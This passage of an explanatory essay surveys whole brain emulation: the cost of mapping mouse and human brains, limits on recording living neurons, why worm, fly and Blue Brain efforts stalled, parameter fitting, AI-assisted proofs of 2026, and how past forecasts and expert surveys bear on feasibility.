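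Another calculation gives a similar answer. Schons puts PATHFINDER's rate at 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. If this means an hour of a person's time, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take 7.4 million hours, or about $74 million at the survey's assumed $10 an hour. Both estimates depend on a result from one set of unusually good images. Missing slices and poor alignment are common in large projects and cause many of the errors that people have to fix.

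Schons now thinks a map of the mouse brain is possible in about five years for $100 million, although later in the same essay he puts the cost of the first one in the low hundreds of millions. The higher figure is safer, because Wellcome estimates that imaging alone would cost at least $200 million. A total of $100 million would require cheaper imaging.

Expansion microscopy might make it cheaper to map a whole mouse brain, because it uses ordinary light microscopes, which cost much less than electron microscopes. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells in water and stretches the tissue evenly until synapses are big enough to see. Light microscopes can also show which proteins are at a synapse. In 2025 a team enlarged mouse cortex about 16-fold and imaged roughly a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope would need about 370 years to image a whole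 mouse brain, and 74 microscopes would need five years. But nobody has expanded and traced a whole mouse brain at this resolution.

E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, is trying to make neurons easier to trace. It uses viruses to give neurons random combinations of 18 proteins, which allow about 262,000 (2^18) different labels. Software can then recognise two pieces of the same neuron even if the tissue between them is missing. In a small block of mouse brain, this made automatic tracing about eight times as accurate. To label a whole brain, the viruses would have to reach nearly every neuron, but one of the better ones reaches only 5 to 20% of cells when injected into the blood.

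Schons multiplies his mouse estimate by a thousand and gets about $100 billion for the first map of a human brain. Finishing it in ten years would take about 30,000 of today's electron microscopes. The images would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (billions of terabytes), at least an eighth of all the digital storage available in the world in 2025. One compression method shrinks such images 128-fold without spoiling the tracing of neurons, which would reduce the total to 16 to 22 exabytes (millions of terabytes). That is a lot for a scientific project, but the largest commercial data centres can already store several exabytes.

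### Recording a living brain

Mapping can proceed slowly because preserved tissue does not change. Technicians can divide a brain among many microscopes, stop when a machine breaks or the money runs out, and continue years later. In 2023, American teams began working towards the next step for the mouse, a map of 10 cubic millimetres, or about 2% of the brain. Changes in government funding in early 2025 seem to have affected one of these projects, led by Harvard, but its technical work has apparently continued.

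Recording cannot be divided up in this way, because researchers have to record all the neurons in a brain at the same time to see how they work together. The animal also has to stay alive and preferably keep behaving normally. Researchers can repeat an experiment on a different region the next day, but the brain's activity will not be exactly the same.

Calcium imaging records the most individual neurons at once, but brain tissue scatters light, which limits the depth of imaging. Ordinary fluorescence microscopes can image 0.2 to 0.3 millimetres into the tissue. Two-photon microscopes reach 0.6 to 0.8 millimetres. They use infrared light, which scatters less, and the fluorescent protein glows only if it absorbs two photons almost simultaneously, which rarely happens outside the point of focus. Three-photon microscopes reach 1 to 1.3 millimetres but heat the tissue more. None of them can reach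 most of a mouse's brain, and a human brain is about 93 millimetres high.

Even where the light reaches, recording more neurons makes the signal noisier, because the laser scans them in turn and spends less time on each. The largest recording so far covered about a million neurons, or 1.4% of a mouse's total, twice a second. Schons calculates that recording every neuron in a mouse 200 times a second would produce 14 billion measurements a second, which is 7,000 times as many. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that researchers' ability to collect data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that pace, a 7,000-fold increase would take 55 years, even if no physical limit prevented it.

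Electrodes are fast enough to record every spike, but each one detects only nearby cells. If one probe could record 1,000 neurons, recording a whole mouse brain would take 70,000 probes in a volume of about half a cubic centimetre. Inserting that many would destroy the tissue they were meant to measure.

The 2025 survey concludes that recording every neuron in a human brain is "permanently out of reach". This is probably right for methods that use light or electrodes. But the survey also describes methods based on ultrasound, which travels much further through soft tissue than light, and says that these might one day record a whole mouse brain cell by cell, though they are still far from doing so. Current ultrasound images show details of about a tenth of a millimetre, several times the width of a neuron. Higher frequencies would show finer detail but fade over a shorter distance. The ultrasound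 equivalent of a calcium sensor takes 3.5 seconds to reach half its full signal, which is far too slow to follow spikes.

Modellers of mammals will therefore have to infer much of what neurons do from their structure. The Allen Institute expects this to remain necessary even with far more computing power. There is some evidence that it can work. In 2021 researchers measured the strength of connections between neurons in slices of mouse cortex, then imaged the same connections with an electron microscope. Larger synapses were reliably stronger, so a good enough map contains at least some of the missing parameters. But how a cell responds to its inputs may depend more on its ion channels and receptors, which electron microscopes do not show.

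Researchers can look for the rest of these rules in a smaller animal. A team from Harvard, Google and the Janelia Research Campus recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish and then scanned the same fish's brain. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019. Rules that hold in a fish may fail in a mouse. To check, researchers could set aside the recordings of some of the mouse neurons in the MICrONS data, predict their activity from the map, and compare the predictions with the recordings.

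## Why the attempts stalled, and which stalls ended

The attempts described so far stalled for different reasons, and some of the obstacles have since gone. A shortage of data holds back models of the mouse brain. Jevons, by contrast, knew every rule his logic piano had to follow and still could not build one for ten terms.

| Attempt | Aim | What was missing | How it stopped | Is the obstacle gone? |
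|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic machines | Draw correct conclusions mechanically | A way to choose useful steps and to turn ordinary questions into symbols | Bigger machines were impractical, and few people needed them | Largely |
| Electrical and mechanical models, 1851–1951 | Learn or adapt as animals do | A search that worked at larger sizes, and data on real wiring | Hull and Ashby gave up their larger plans | Yes for learning machines, partly for models of nerves |
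| Logic Theorist, GPS and Cyc | Reason as people do | Rules of thumb and knowledge that nobody had to write by hand | British AI lost support after 1973, and Cyc never began to grow by itself | Yes for performance, less so for explaining human thought |
| Cell assemblies and the perceptron | Learn from experience as a brain does | A way to train several layers, with enough data and computing | Funding and interest had shrunk by 1970 | Yes for learning, no for modelling the brain |
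| Worm | Reproduce the behaviour of a whole nervous system | Measured parameters, and signals that travel outside the wiring | Several projects ended unfinished, while others continue | Partly |
| Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project | Rebuild brain tissue from general rules and, in Markram's version, a human brain | Measured wiring and parameters, and an agreed goal | Funding ended in 2023, and Blue Brain closed in 2024 | No |
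| Fruit fly | Predict behaviour from a mapped brain, and later drive a body | Parameters, internal states and a simulated nerve cord | It has not stopped | Partly, since maps now include the nerve cord |
| Mouse- and human-sized simulations | Run networks as large as a mammal's brain | At first computing power, now wiring and recordings | Most runs were one-off demonstrations | Yes for computing with simple neurons, no for data |

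### What held them back

Several projects that otherwise had little in common stopped because their searches grew exponentially. Jevons's list of combinations doubled with each new term, Ashby's homeostat took ten times as long for each new environment, and GPS had a dozen choices at every step. A faster machine would have helped little in any of these cases. Running a brain model doesn't require such a search, because the model calculates each state from the one before. But modellers have the same problem when they look for unknown parameters. If each of k synapses could have any of ten strengths, there are 10^k combinations to consider.

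Cyc suffered most from the need to enter knowledge by hand, and Leibniz's unfinished encyclopedia had the same weakness. Brain mapping also takes years of manual work, because people have to correct the software's tracing errors. That work has an end, since a brain contains a fixed number of neurons, whereas nobody could say when Cyc would have enough knowledge.

A lack of computing power held back the perceptron and the early brain-sized simulations. It does not explain why attempts to emulate the worm stalled, since the worm has only 302 neurons, and it no longer limits attempts to emulate the fly. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, one graphics processor can now simulate a nervous system the size of an insect's.

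The worm models lacked measurements. In *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (2023), Haspel, Boyden and colleagues praised OpenWorm for starting the work but concluded, "Data was the limiting factor all along." Experimenters had mostly recorded which neurons are active together, which does not show how strongly one drives another. The same shortage limits models of flies and mammals.

Without an agreed test of success, researchers can still build a model, but it is hard to tell whether the model has failed. A logic machine's conclusion can be checked for validity, but assessors and critics judged the Human Brain Project by different goals. Eon could call its fly an upload because no accepted standard ruled that out. Standard tests now exist for predicting neural activity, but the 2025 survey calls for tests that also cover behaviour in a body and responses when experimenters interfere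 with the brain.

Money and organisation mattered too, though less consistently. Nemaload might have lasted longer with a million dollars, but the Human Brain Project had €607 million and still lacked the measurements. By the survey's estimate, fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, so a few departures can change the field's course. Haspel and colleagues think neuroscience has also concentrated on the wrong animal. Most research on neural circuits uses mice, in which experimenters can observe only a tiny part of the nervous system. The group calculates that a single automated set-up could test about 50,000 worms a year, and that experiments on this scale could cover all the worm's roughly 90,000 pairs of neurons.

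### The parameter problem

Fitting a model means working backwards from what an animal does to the parameters that produced it. This is difficult because different parameters can produce the same behavior.

Suppose neuron A drives neuron B with strength a, and B drives neuron C with strength b. If each neuron's activity is the strength of its input multiplied by the activity of the neuron before it, then

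activity of C = a × b × activity of A

An experimenter who records A and C and finds C always six times as active learns only that the strengths a and b multiply to 6. They could be 1 and 6, 2 and 3, or 6 and 1, and more recordings of A and C can't show which. Averaging (1, 6) and (6, 1) gives (3.5, 3.5), which would make C about twelve times as active as A. A model built from the averages of many animals can therefore behave unlike any of them.

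Stimulating B directly distinguishes the candidates, because C's response then reveals b. Recording B would also work here, but recording every neuron is not always enough. If C receives signals from two neurons that always fire together, the recordings determine only the sum of the two strengths. Stimulating one neuron without the other reveals each strength separately, which is why the 2025 survey recommends more experiments that perturb neurons as well as record them.

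Lappalainen and colleagues had a detailed wiring map, and training their fly-vision model on a task was then enough to work out how the neurons interact. Haspel and colleagues' claim that it is "essentially impossible" to work this out from behaviour or ongoing activity is therefore too strong as a general rule.

### Twenty million lobster circuits

*Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (Prinz, Bucher and Marder, 2004) works out how many solutions the problem has in one small circuit, a cluster of neurons near a lobster's stomach. The circuit produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of cells fire bursts in a fixed order about every 1.5 seconds. The pacemaker group inhibits the other two, which rebound and fire one after the other when the inhibition ends.

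Prinz and colleagues represented each group by one model neuron and linked the three with seven synapses. They tried five or six strengths for each synapse, ranging from no effect to enough to hold the receiving cell's voltage almost fixed. They also tried five or six versions of each neuron, which differed in their ion channel densities. This gave 5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000 circuits, and simulating them all took several months.

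| Requirement | Circuits that met it | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| The three neurons burst in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| Fifteen features of the rhythm fall within the normal range of 99 real lobsters | 452,516 | 2.2% |
| All fifteen are within 10% of one chosen rhythm (fast, medium or slow) | 534, 633 or 207 | 0.001 to 0.003% |

Every combination of neuron versions could produce a normal rhythm with suitable synapses. Six of the seven synapses could take any of the tested strengths, including zero, if the others compensated. The seventh, between the two follower neurons, was almost always weak in working circuits, as it is in real animals. Fast and slow circuits used different versions of the pacemaker, so the speed of the rhythm gave some information about which version a circuit had.

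Identifying one circuit out of 20,250,000 takes about 24 yes-or-no answers. Knowing that the circuit produces a normal rhythm reduces the number of candidates by a factor of 45, which is equivalent to between five and six of those answers, or less than a quarter of the information needed. The parameters still matter, because nearly 98% of the combinations did not produce a normal rhythm.

Prinz and colleagues called their circuits "semi-realistic". They left out two types of neuron, and they noted that fewer circuits might pass if each also had to work under the influence of neuromodulators. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of models can show how real circuits vary at all. Experiments have since partly answered that question. According to Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, many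 important parameters of this circuit vary two- to sixfold in crustaceans. That is much less variation than in the model circuits.

Marder's group also exposed crabs to changes in temperature, acidity and potassium. The rhythm survived large changes in all the animals, but it broke down under more extreme conditions, which revealed hidden differences between them. Many sets of parameters can model a typical lobster. A copy of a particular lobster should also lose its rhythm under the same conditions as that lobster, which is a much stricter test than producing a normal rhythm.

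A wiring map would supply only part of what such a copy needs, because electron microscopes show the synapses but not the neurons' ion channels. A later modelling study, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, found that the same rhythm tolerates changes in its synapses better than changes in those channels.

### How much a connectome settles

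A connectome can still narrow the possibilities a great deal if researchers also record some of the neurons. *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) tested this with pairs of artificial networks. The teacher network stood for a brain. The student network had the teacher's wiring but not the properties of its individual neurons, such as how strongly each responds to input. The researchers trained the student to match the activity of some of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it could predict the activity of the rest.

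Matching a few neurons was enough to predict the others well above chance, but only for students that had the wiring. The results held for several teachers, including two with wiring from real flies, one based on a larval circuit that controls movement and the other on the adult's compass circuit.

The number of recorded neurons a student needs depends on the dimensionality of the activity, which is roughly how many independent patterns it contains, and not on the size of the network. A simplified compass shows why. Suppose that when the fly faces direction θ, a neuron that prefers direction p has the activity

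cos(θ − p) = cos p × cos θ + sin p × sin θ

When the direction is θ, a neuron that prefers 0° has activity cos θ, and one that prefers 90° has activity sin θ. If these activities are 0.6 and 0.8, a neuron that prefers 30° must have activity 0.87 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.92. Two recordings are therefore enough to calculate the activity of the whole ring, however many neurons it has, as long as the wiring shows which direction each neuron prefers.

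This is good news for anyone modelling a mammal, because recordings will cover only a small share of its neurons. But a whole brain doing many things must have more independent patterns than a compass, and nobody knows how many. The student networks also had an advantage that brain modellers lack, because the teacher's signals travelled only along wiring that the student also had. A worm's signals also travel by other routes.

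### How the thinking machines came through

Brain models still lack data, but trained networks now do much of what the builders of logic machines and symbolic programs wanted. Peirce could not see how a machine would find a proof of 70 or 80 steps. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he found with the company's language model, Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge published no conventional paper. He wrote the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language precise enough for a computer to check every step.

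The day after the release, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled it, and several independent programs had checked it, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed that the result depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

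Two weeks later, AI at OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The counterexample is a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure (GeekRadar, *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?*, 2026). OpenAI gave two proofs. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) notes that one already has a Lean version. The other uses a method Morrison helped develop, and Morrison has begun formalising it.

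Lean's checker is a symbolic program that follows rules, as its distant relative the logic piano did, and it could not find the proof alone. People also have less to translate than Stanhope's users did. For the Riemann hypothesis, they had to make sure that one short formal statement meant what mathematicians mean by it, and experts had already vetted that statement for Lean's mathematical library.

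Understanding the result is harder. Rubinstein is writing a guide to the proof with help from AI. On 22 November his draft had 265 pages and still relied on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove. Mathematicians already have a clear conclusion and need to work out why it is true, whereas users of the logic piano had to work out the conclusion itself.

Learning from data removed the need to write knowledge down by hand. Meta trained Llama 3.1, the language model behind Centaur, on about 15 trillion words and word fragments, compared with Cyc's 30 million assertions. By adjusting its weights to predict the next fragment, the network picked up much of the common sense that Lenat's staff had tried to list.

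Training also produces the rules of thumb that Lighthill thought people would always have to supply. If a trained network can reduce twelve choices at each step to the two most promising, a search of 15 steps has 32,768 paths instead of 1.5 × 10^16. This only delays the combinatorial explosion. At a million paths a second, searching to 60 steps with two choices per step would still take over 36,000 years, so for long proofs the network has to narrow the choices much further.

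None of this would have worked at the size of Rosenblatt's machine. The Mark I had at most 512 × 8 = 4,096 adjustable weights, while the version of Llama used for Centaur has 70 billion. Training it takes roughly six calculations per weight for each word fragment, or about 6 × 10^24 in all. The IBM 704 that ran the first perceptron could do about 12,000 additions a second, so the same training would have taken it about 17 trillion years.

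Backpropagation was widely known by 1986, but a network trained this way did not win a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin until 2012. That network learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs and ran on two graphics processors. A good training method therefore also needed enough data and computing power.

Language models also had the advantage that a computer can score their progress automatically. It can compare a predicted word with the one already in the text, and Lean can check a proof without a person reading it. For a brain model, each new test of this kind needs more measurements from an animal.

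### Aeroplanes and birds

Engineers built aeroplanes without copying birds, and by analogy a thinking machine need not copy a brain. The success of trained networks makes this hard to dispute, at least for the many intellectual tasks they now do well.

This does not show that copying a brain is a dead end. The existence of airliners does not settle whether anyone could build a mechanical sparrow, which depends on motors, materials and knowledge of sparrows. Likewise, Alpöge's proof is no evidence about whether a model of the worm can predict what happens when an experimenter silences a neuron.

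The analogy is also imperfect, because aeroplanes do have wings. Trained networks likewise kept a few features of neurons and dropped the rest. They show that some intelligent systems can work without spikes or neuromodulators, but not that a coarse emulation of a particular brain could leave them out. That brain may depend on them, as the worm depends on tyramine to finish a turn.

Trained networks weaken one motive for emulation, since nobody needs to copy a brain to get a machine that can prove theorems. This could draw money and people away from emulation. Other motives remain, including understanding how memory works and testing treatments for brain disease. The 2025 survey adds that some people hope for AI with an architecture like ours, which might be easier to align with human values.

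### Help from trained networks

The same technology could also make emulation easier. In tests, PATHFINDER has made proofreading much faster, and language models help with programming. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026), a model of the fruit fly, used Claude to write part of its code, which the researchers then reviewed.

Newer simulation software can fit a brain model using the same kind of calculation as backpropagation, so modellers can adjust thousands of parameters at once instead of trying every combination. Lappalainen and colleagues fitted their visual model this way.

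Another method allows for the possibility that many answers fit. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* (2020) applied it to the pyloric circuit in crabs, using a model with 31 parameters. The researchers simulated the circuit with many sets of parameters and trained a network to infer from the activity which sets could have produced it. This maps all the plausible sets and shows where a change in one parameter can compensate for a change in another. Prinz and colleagues could test only a few values of each parameter, but this method covers the range between them.

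Boyden and Körding suggest using AI to estimate what the molecules in a neuron do, much as the program AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins. If this worked, researchers could get some parameters from a map of molecules and wiring without recording every cell.

AI cannot recover information that the measurements do not contain. In the chain of three neurons, a perfect fitting program would determine only that ab = 6, but it could select B as the next neuron to stimulate. Dalrymple planned to have a program choose Nemaload's experiments in this way, and Beiran and Litwin-Kumar developed a theory for estimating which neurons to record first to improve a model's predictions the most.

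## How far past failures and forecasts bear on feasibility

Dalrymple planned his worm experiments in 2011 and expected to finish in two or three years. When a LessWrong reader asked him for a forecast that people could check later, he gave a 76% chance that "a complete functional simulation" of the worm's nervous system would exist by June 2014, and a 99.8% chance by the start of 2020. Nobody has built one yet. Only one in 500 forecasts made with 99.8% confidence should fail. *No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years*, which reproduces the exchange, also quotes his admission that he was prone to "putting ridiculously near-future dates on major breakthroughs".

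Misses like this are easy to find, and sceptics cite them as evidence that brain emulation will not work. They clearly count against the predicted dates, but whether they also count against the methods, or against emulation in principle, depends on why each attempt failed and on which forecasts people make and remember.

### Dates that passed

In a 1958 paper, Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them. The first two predictions came true almost 30 years late, when a program settled the Robbins conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, in 1996 and IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The prediction about psychology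 still has not come true.

Markram's best-known forecast was about simulating the human brain. On 22 July 2009 he told a TED audience in Oxford, "We can do it within 10 years", and offered to send a hologram to talk to them if he succeeded. Exactly ten years later, *The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019) reported that he had not. Markram blamed political resistance for slowing the work and gave no new date. He also said he had never intended the simulation to do much, only to let scientists test hypotheses without using an animal, which is hard to reconcile with his offer of a talking hologram.

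Sandberg and Bostrom were more careful in 2008. They thought that human brain emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if compartment models were detailed enough, and that emulations of simple mammals would be possible one to two decades earlier. Neither deadline has passed. They also listed milestones, without dates. These are the main ones:

| Milestone | Position in late 2026 |
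|---|---|
| Establish which level of detail is enough | Open |
| Show that scans reveal how neurons and synapses function | Partial evidence, such as the link between a synapse's size and its strength |
| Make a complete inventory of a nervous system, including the electrical properties of its cells | Wiring maps only |
| Simulate a whole organism from data typical of its species | Crude versions of the worm and the fly |
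| Emulate a particular worm or similarly simple animal | Not achieved |
| Emulate a particular insect or snail, including its ability to learn | Not achieved |
| Emulate a mouse or rat, then a larger mammal, then a person | Not achieved |

Their hardware forecast was much more accurate. They extended the trend in supercomputer speed and expected machines to reach 10^18 calculations a second by 2019, which they estimated would be enough to simulate a network of spiking neurons the size of a human brain. A machine on the official rankings first reached that speed in 2022.

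Sandberg and Bostrom expected large emulations to be limited by computing power and by money for automated scanning. The summary of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* instead names experimental data as the main barrier. They were partly right, since scanning supplies some of that data. But they underestimated how hard it would be to measure living neurons, even though they had noted that researchers still lacked detailed electrical measurements from the worm.

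### Pessimists who were wrong

In a 1979 essay, Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA, told neuroscientists that it was no use asking for the impossible, such as an exact wiring diagram of a cubic millimetre of brain together with the firing of all its neurons. The MICrONS consortium has since recorded and mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. Schons puts the cost at $100 million. The Allen Institute, which took part, calls the result "something long thought impossible".

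Nobody has yet fully done what Crick described. The consortium recorded only some of the neurons, at no more than ten images a second, and people have corrected only a small share of the wiring. But nobody would now choose a cubic millimetre as an example of the impossible. Rosenblatt doubted whether anyone could check a wiring diagram against real tissue, and the worm map of 1986 resolved that doubt only 24 years later.

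Other pessimistic forecasts are much harder to test. BioEdge's *Mind the gap* contrasts the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects brain uploading to be possible by 2045, with the sceptical neuroscientist Kenneth Miller, under a headline that uploading "could take centuries". We will know within 20 years whether Kurzweil is right. Only an early success could show that a forecast of centuries was too pessimistic, and nobody alive today will find out whether it was too optimistic. Whoever is right, a list of failed forecasts will therefore contain mostly optimistic ones for a long time.

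### Who makes forecasts, and which ones people remember

Most people who publish dates for brain emulation hope to build one. Dalrymple and Markram were both forecasting their own projects. A neuroscientist who thinks emulating the worm is 50 years away is unlikely to start a project or announce a date. Like the forecasts, the attempts are a biased sample, because the people who most underestimate the difficulty are the most likely to start early. The record therefore contains many premature attempts.

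Bold forecasts are also more memorable. Seung, writing in Scientific American, called Markram's promise "a sound bite that traveled around the world". Dalrymple gave his percentages for entry on PredictionBook, a website for recording forecasts, but nobody entered them, and people know about them only because someone checked ten years later what had happened. Crick's remark is well known among people who map brains, partly because they enjoy having nearly refuted it.

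The need to raise money also favors earlier forecasts. Markram's initiative won European flagship status less than four years after the TED talk. The summary of the 2025 survey tells potential donors that anyone entering the field "can have outsized impact", and lists projects they could fund for amounts from $100,000 to more than $10 billion. A team that expected no results before 2100 would have trouble raising the money, though this incentive does not make the survey's estimates wrong.

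Successes also tend to drop off the list of attempts. When researchers finished the worm's wiring diagram, and later the fly's, people counted these as achievements in mapping and kept the name "brain emulation" for the unfinished part. A list of attempts at complete emulation will contain only failures until one succeeds, as a list of attempts to climb Everest did until 1953.

These biases make old forecasts a poor guide to whether emulation is feasible, and they are also a good reason to distrust new dates. Beating the chess champion took 39 years instead of the predicted ten. If the current estimate of three to eight years for emulating a fly were wrong by the same factor, it would take about 12 to 31 years. One example from another field cannot establish the right correction, and unfulfilled promises like Markram's may need a much larger one.

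### How much a failure should change a belief

Bayes' rule shows how much one failure should change someone's mind. Suppose that a person gives a probability of 0.70 to the claim that a faithful emulation of the worm is feasible, in the sense that known methods would produce one with enough money and data. Then a project fails. If the worm is not feasible, failure was certain. If it is feasible, the project still had some probability p of failing. The new probability is

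P(feasible after the failure) = 0.70 × p / (0.70 × p + 0.30 × 1)

All the numbers here are illustrative. Only p differs between the two cases below.

| Project that failed | p | Calculation | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| It lacked essential measurements | 0.95 | 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.30) | 0.69 |
| It had complete data from the same animals | 0.30 | 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.30) | 0.41 |

The project without the measurements would almost certainly have failed even if its goal were feasible, so its failure is very weak evidence against feasibility. It would take 23 or 24 independent failures of this kind to lower the probability of feasibility as much as a single failure with complete data.

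Failures that share a cause are even weaker evidence. Five independent failures with p = 0.95 would lower the probability from 0.70 to 0.64. But if all five projects failed because nobody could yet measure the strengths of the worm's connections, the later failures were predictable from the first, and the probability should stay near 0.69.

This reasoning is weak because someone can choose the 95% afterwards to protect a favourite view. Anyone who shared Dalrymple's confidence in 2011 thought there was at most a 0.2% chance of not having the worm by 2020 if it was feasible. With p = 0.002, the formula gives less than 0.01. That person should have either almost given up on the worm or admitted that the forecast assumed a project that would keep running, whereas Dalrymple left his project in 2012.

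Most of the worm's history belongs in the first row of the table. The early projects guessed or fitted their connection strengths, and Nemaload ended before it produced a model. The Princeton atlas counts more against feasibility, because its researchers had measured signals across most of the head and still could not get a model based on the wiring to fit them well. If that result had an 80% chance of occurring if emulating the worm is feasible, and was certain otherwise, it would lower the probability of feasibility from 0.70 to 0.65. Nobody has yet run the experiment in the second row.

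No digital worm existed by 2020, so Dalrymple's date was wrong. The missed date should have only slightly reduced confidence that known methods could work, and hardly reduced confidence that emulating a worm is possible in principle.

### The argument from repeated failure

Critics of emulation usually start with the worm C. elegans. Schons summarises their argument as saying that researchers have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986 and still have no convincing digital worm, so they can hardly hope to emulate anything bigger. One possible reply to this version of the argument is that attempts to emulate the worm lacked data.

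A better version uses that reply as evidence. Each time a model disappoints, supporters name another missing ingredient: first the wiring, then the strengths and thresholds, then the chemicals that travel outside synapses. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* mentions further candidates, including hormones, glial cells (brain cells other than neurons), ion concentrations and perhaps even the way signalling molecules diffuse. If this list has no end, there may be no level of detail at which a modeller can safely stop. Brains would then lack the scale separation that emulation depends on, and we would expect repeated failures.

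Supporters often identified the missing ingredients before a project failed, which weakens this argument. Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out the lack of electrical measurements in 2008, before OpenWorm existed. Dalrymple explained in 2011, before his own project stopped, why the connectome would not be enough. Adding measurements has also helped. The signals the Princeton group measured predicted which neurons are active together better than the wiring did. This is some evidence that the missing ingredients can be found, although it does not show how many remain.

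Failure with the worm also does not guarantee failure with bigger animals, such as fish. According to Schons, a crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and its body bends into shapes that no current tracking algorithm can follow. Partly for this reason, researchers have recorded a smaller share of the worm's neurons than of the larval zebrafish's, although the fish has hundreds of times as many.

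The reply explains why past failures are weak evidence, but it provides no evidence that the next attempt will work. The forecasts that missed their dates were still wrong. The claim that about $100 million would be enough to emulate the brain of an insect or a small fish remains untested, since no team has spent that much on the whole task.

In their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom borrow a useful standard from the writer Nick Szabo called "falsifiable design". People who propose an untested technology should list their untested assumptions and the experiments that could reduce the uncertainty. For the worm, researchers could state before the next large attempt which measurements they would accept as complete. If the model then failed, they could not blame something they had left out without admitting that their theory had been wrong. Small animals are best suited to this because, as Skuhersky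 points out in Asterisk, the worm, the fly and the larval zebrafish are the only usual candidates with brains shallow enough for microscopes to record whole.

### What experts expect now

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists, some of whom study the physical basis of memory. They asked each person for the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated a worm, and asked the same for a mouse and a human. The other estimates in this table come from Schons and the Allen Institute.

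| Estimate | Small animal | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscientists surveyed in 2024, median for 50% confidence | 2045 (worm) | 2065 | 2125 |
| The same, medians for 10% and 90% | 2035 and 2055 | 2045 and 2095 | 2075 and 2200 |
| Schons, 2026 | Three to eight years (fly or larval fish) | 2030s | Late 2040s |
| Allen Institute, 2026 | Three to eight years (fly or larval fish) | No date | A few decades |

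The median neuroscientist expects a worm emulation more than ten years after Schons expects one of a fly or a fish. Part of the gap comes from the survey's definition, which required an emulation's responses to be indistinguishable from those of the animal it copied. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many animals, so they would not preserve any individual's memories or personality. The rest of the gap may reflect optimism among people who work on emulation.

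The survey avoids some of the selection effects described above. Its invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so emulation enthusiasts had no special reason to answer. But only 12% of the memory researchers and 7% of the others responded, and they had to choose from widely spaced years. Anyone who thought 2095 too early for a human brain had to choose 2125 or later.

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also asked whether anyone could, in theory, use an ideally preserved brain to build an emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memories. The median probability was 40% if researchers had recordings only from other members of the species, and 62% if they had also recorded the animal's own brain cells. Neither estimate takes cost into account.

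The 40% scenario is the more realistic one for a human brain, because nobody knows how to record all of a living person's neurons. Yet the median respondent also gave human emulation a 50% chance by 2125. Medians from separate questions need not be consistent, and some respondents may have expected new ways of recording. Still, the 40% estimate makes the 2125 date look less reliable.

Schons's estimates depend on a sequence of successes. He thinks a project costing about $100 million could produce an accurate model of a brain with fewer than a million neurons. If that works, he expects a convincing mouse emulation for about $1 billion, and later a human one for tens of billions. He allows that costs could be ten times as high, and that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer. With the longest delay, the human emulation would arrive in the late 2090s, much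 closer to the survey's median than his headline date is.

The Allen Institute's estimate draws on the survey that Schons led, so it is not an independent check. For a human brain, the estimate assumes computing on the scale of a data centre, unprecedented funding, and a way to infer what many neurons do from their structure.

Estimates for mapping a mouse brain's wiring diagram show how much depends on funding. MIT's McGovern Institute reports that researchers expect it to take another 10 to 15 years, whereas Schons describes a route that would take about five. Schons's estimate assumes the project is funded, but a forecast also has to consider whether it will be. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) simulated many possible courses for funding, scanning, computing and neuroscience. He found a significant chance of human brain emulation before 2064 if it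 is feasible at all, and allowed that it might not be "even in theory".

A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, compares these dates with forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. It puts human brain emulation without AGI in the mid-2040s at the earliest. This date is its interpretation of existing expert estimates, which, according to the memo, generally refer to simulating a brain for a few seconds. An emulation that stayed accurate long enough to be useful would presumably arrive later.

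The memo predicts that AGI will come first and that emulation could follow several years later, but probably not within months. Preparing, slicing and scanning a human brain would take months, and so would tests on mice. Collecting data on how neurons behave would take months more unless simulations could replace most of the experiments. Schons likewise expects AI to speed up some steps enormously, but he doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps. The mathematical proofs of late 2026 are weak evidence against his view, because finding them didn't require staining or slicing tissue.
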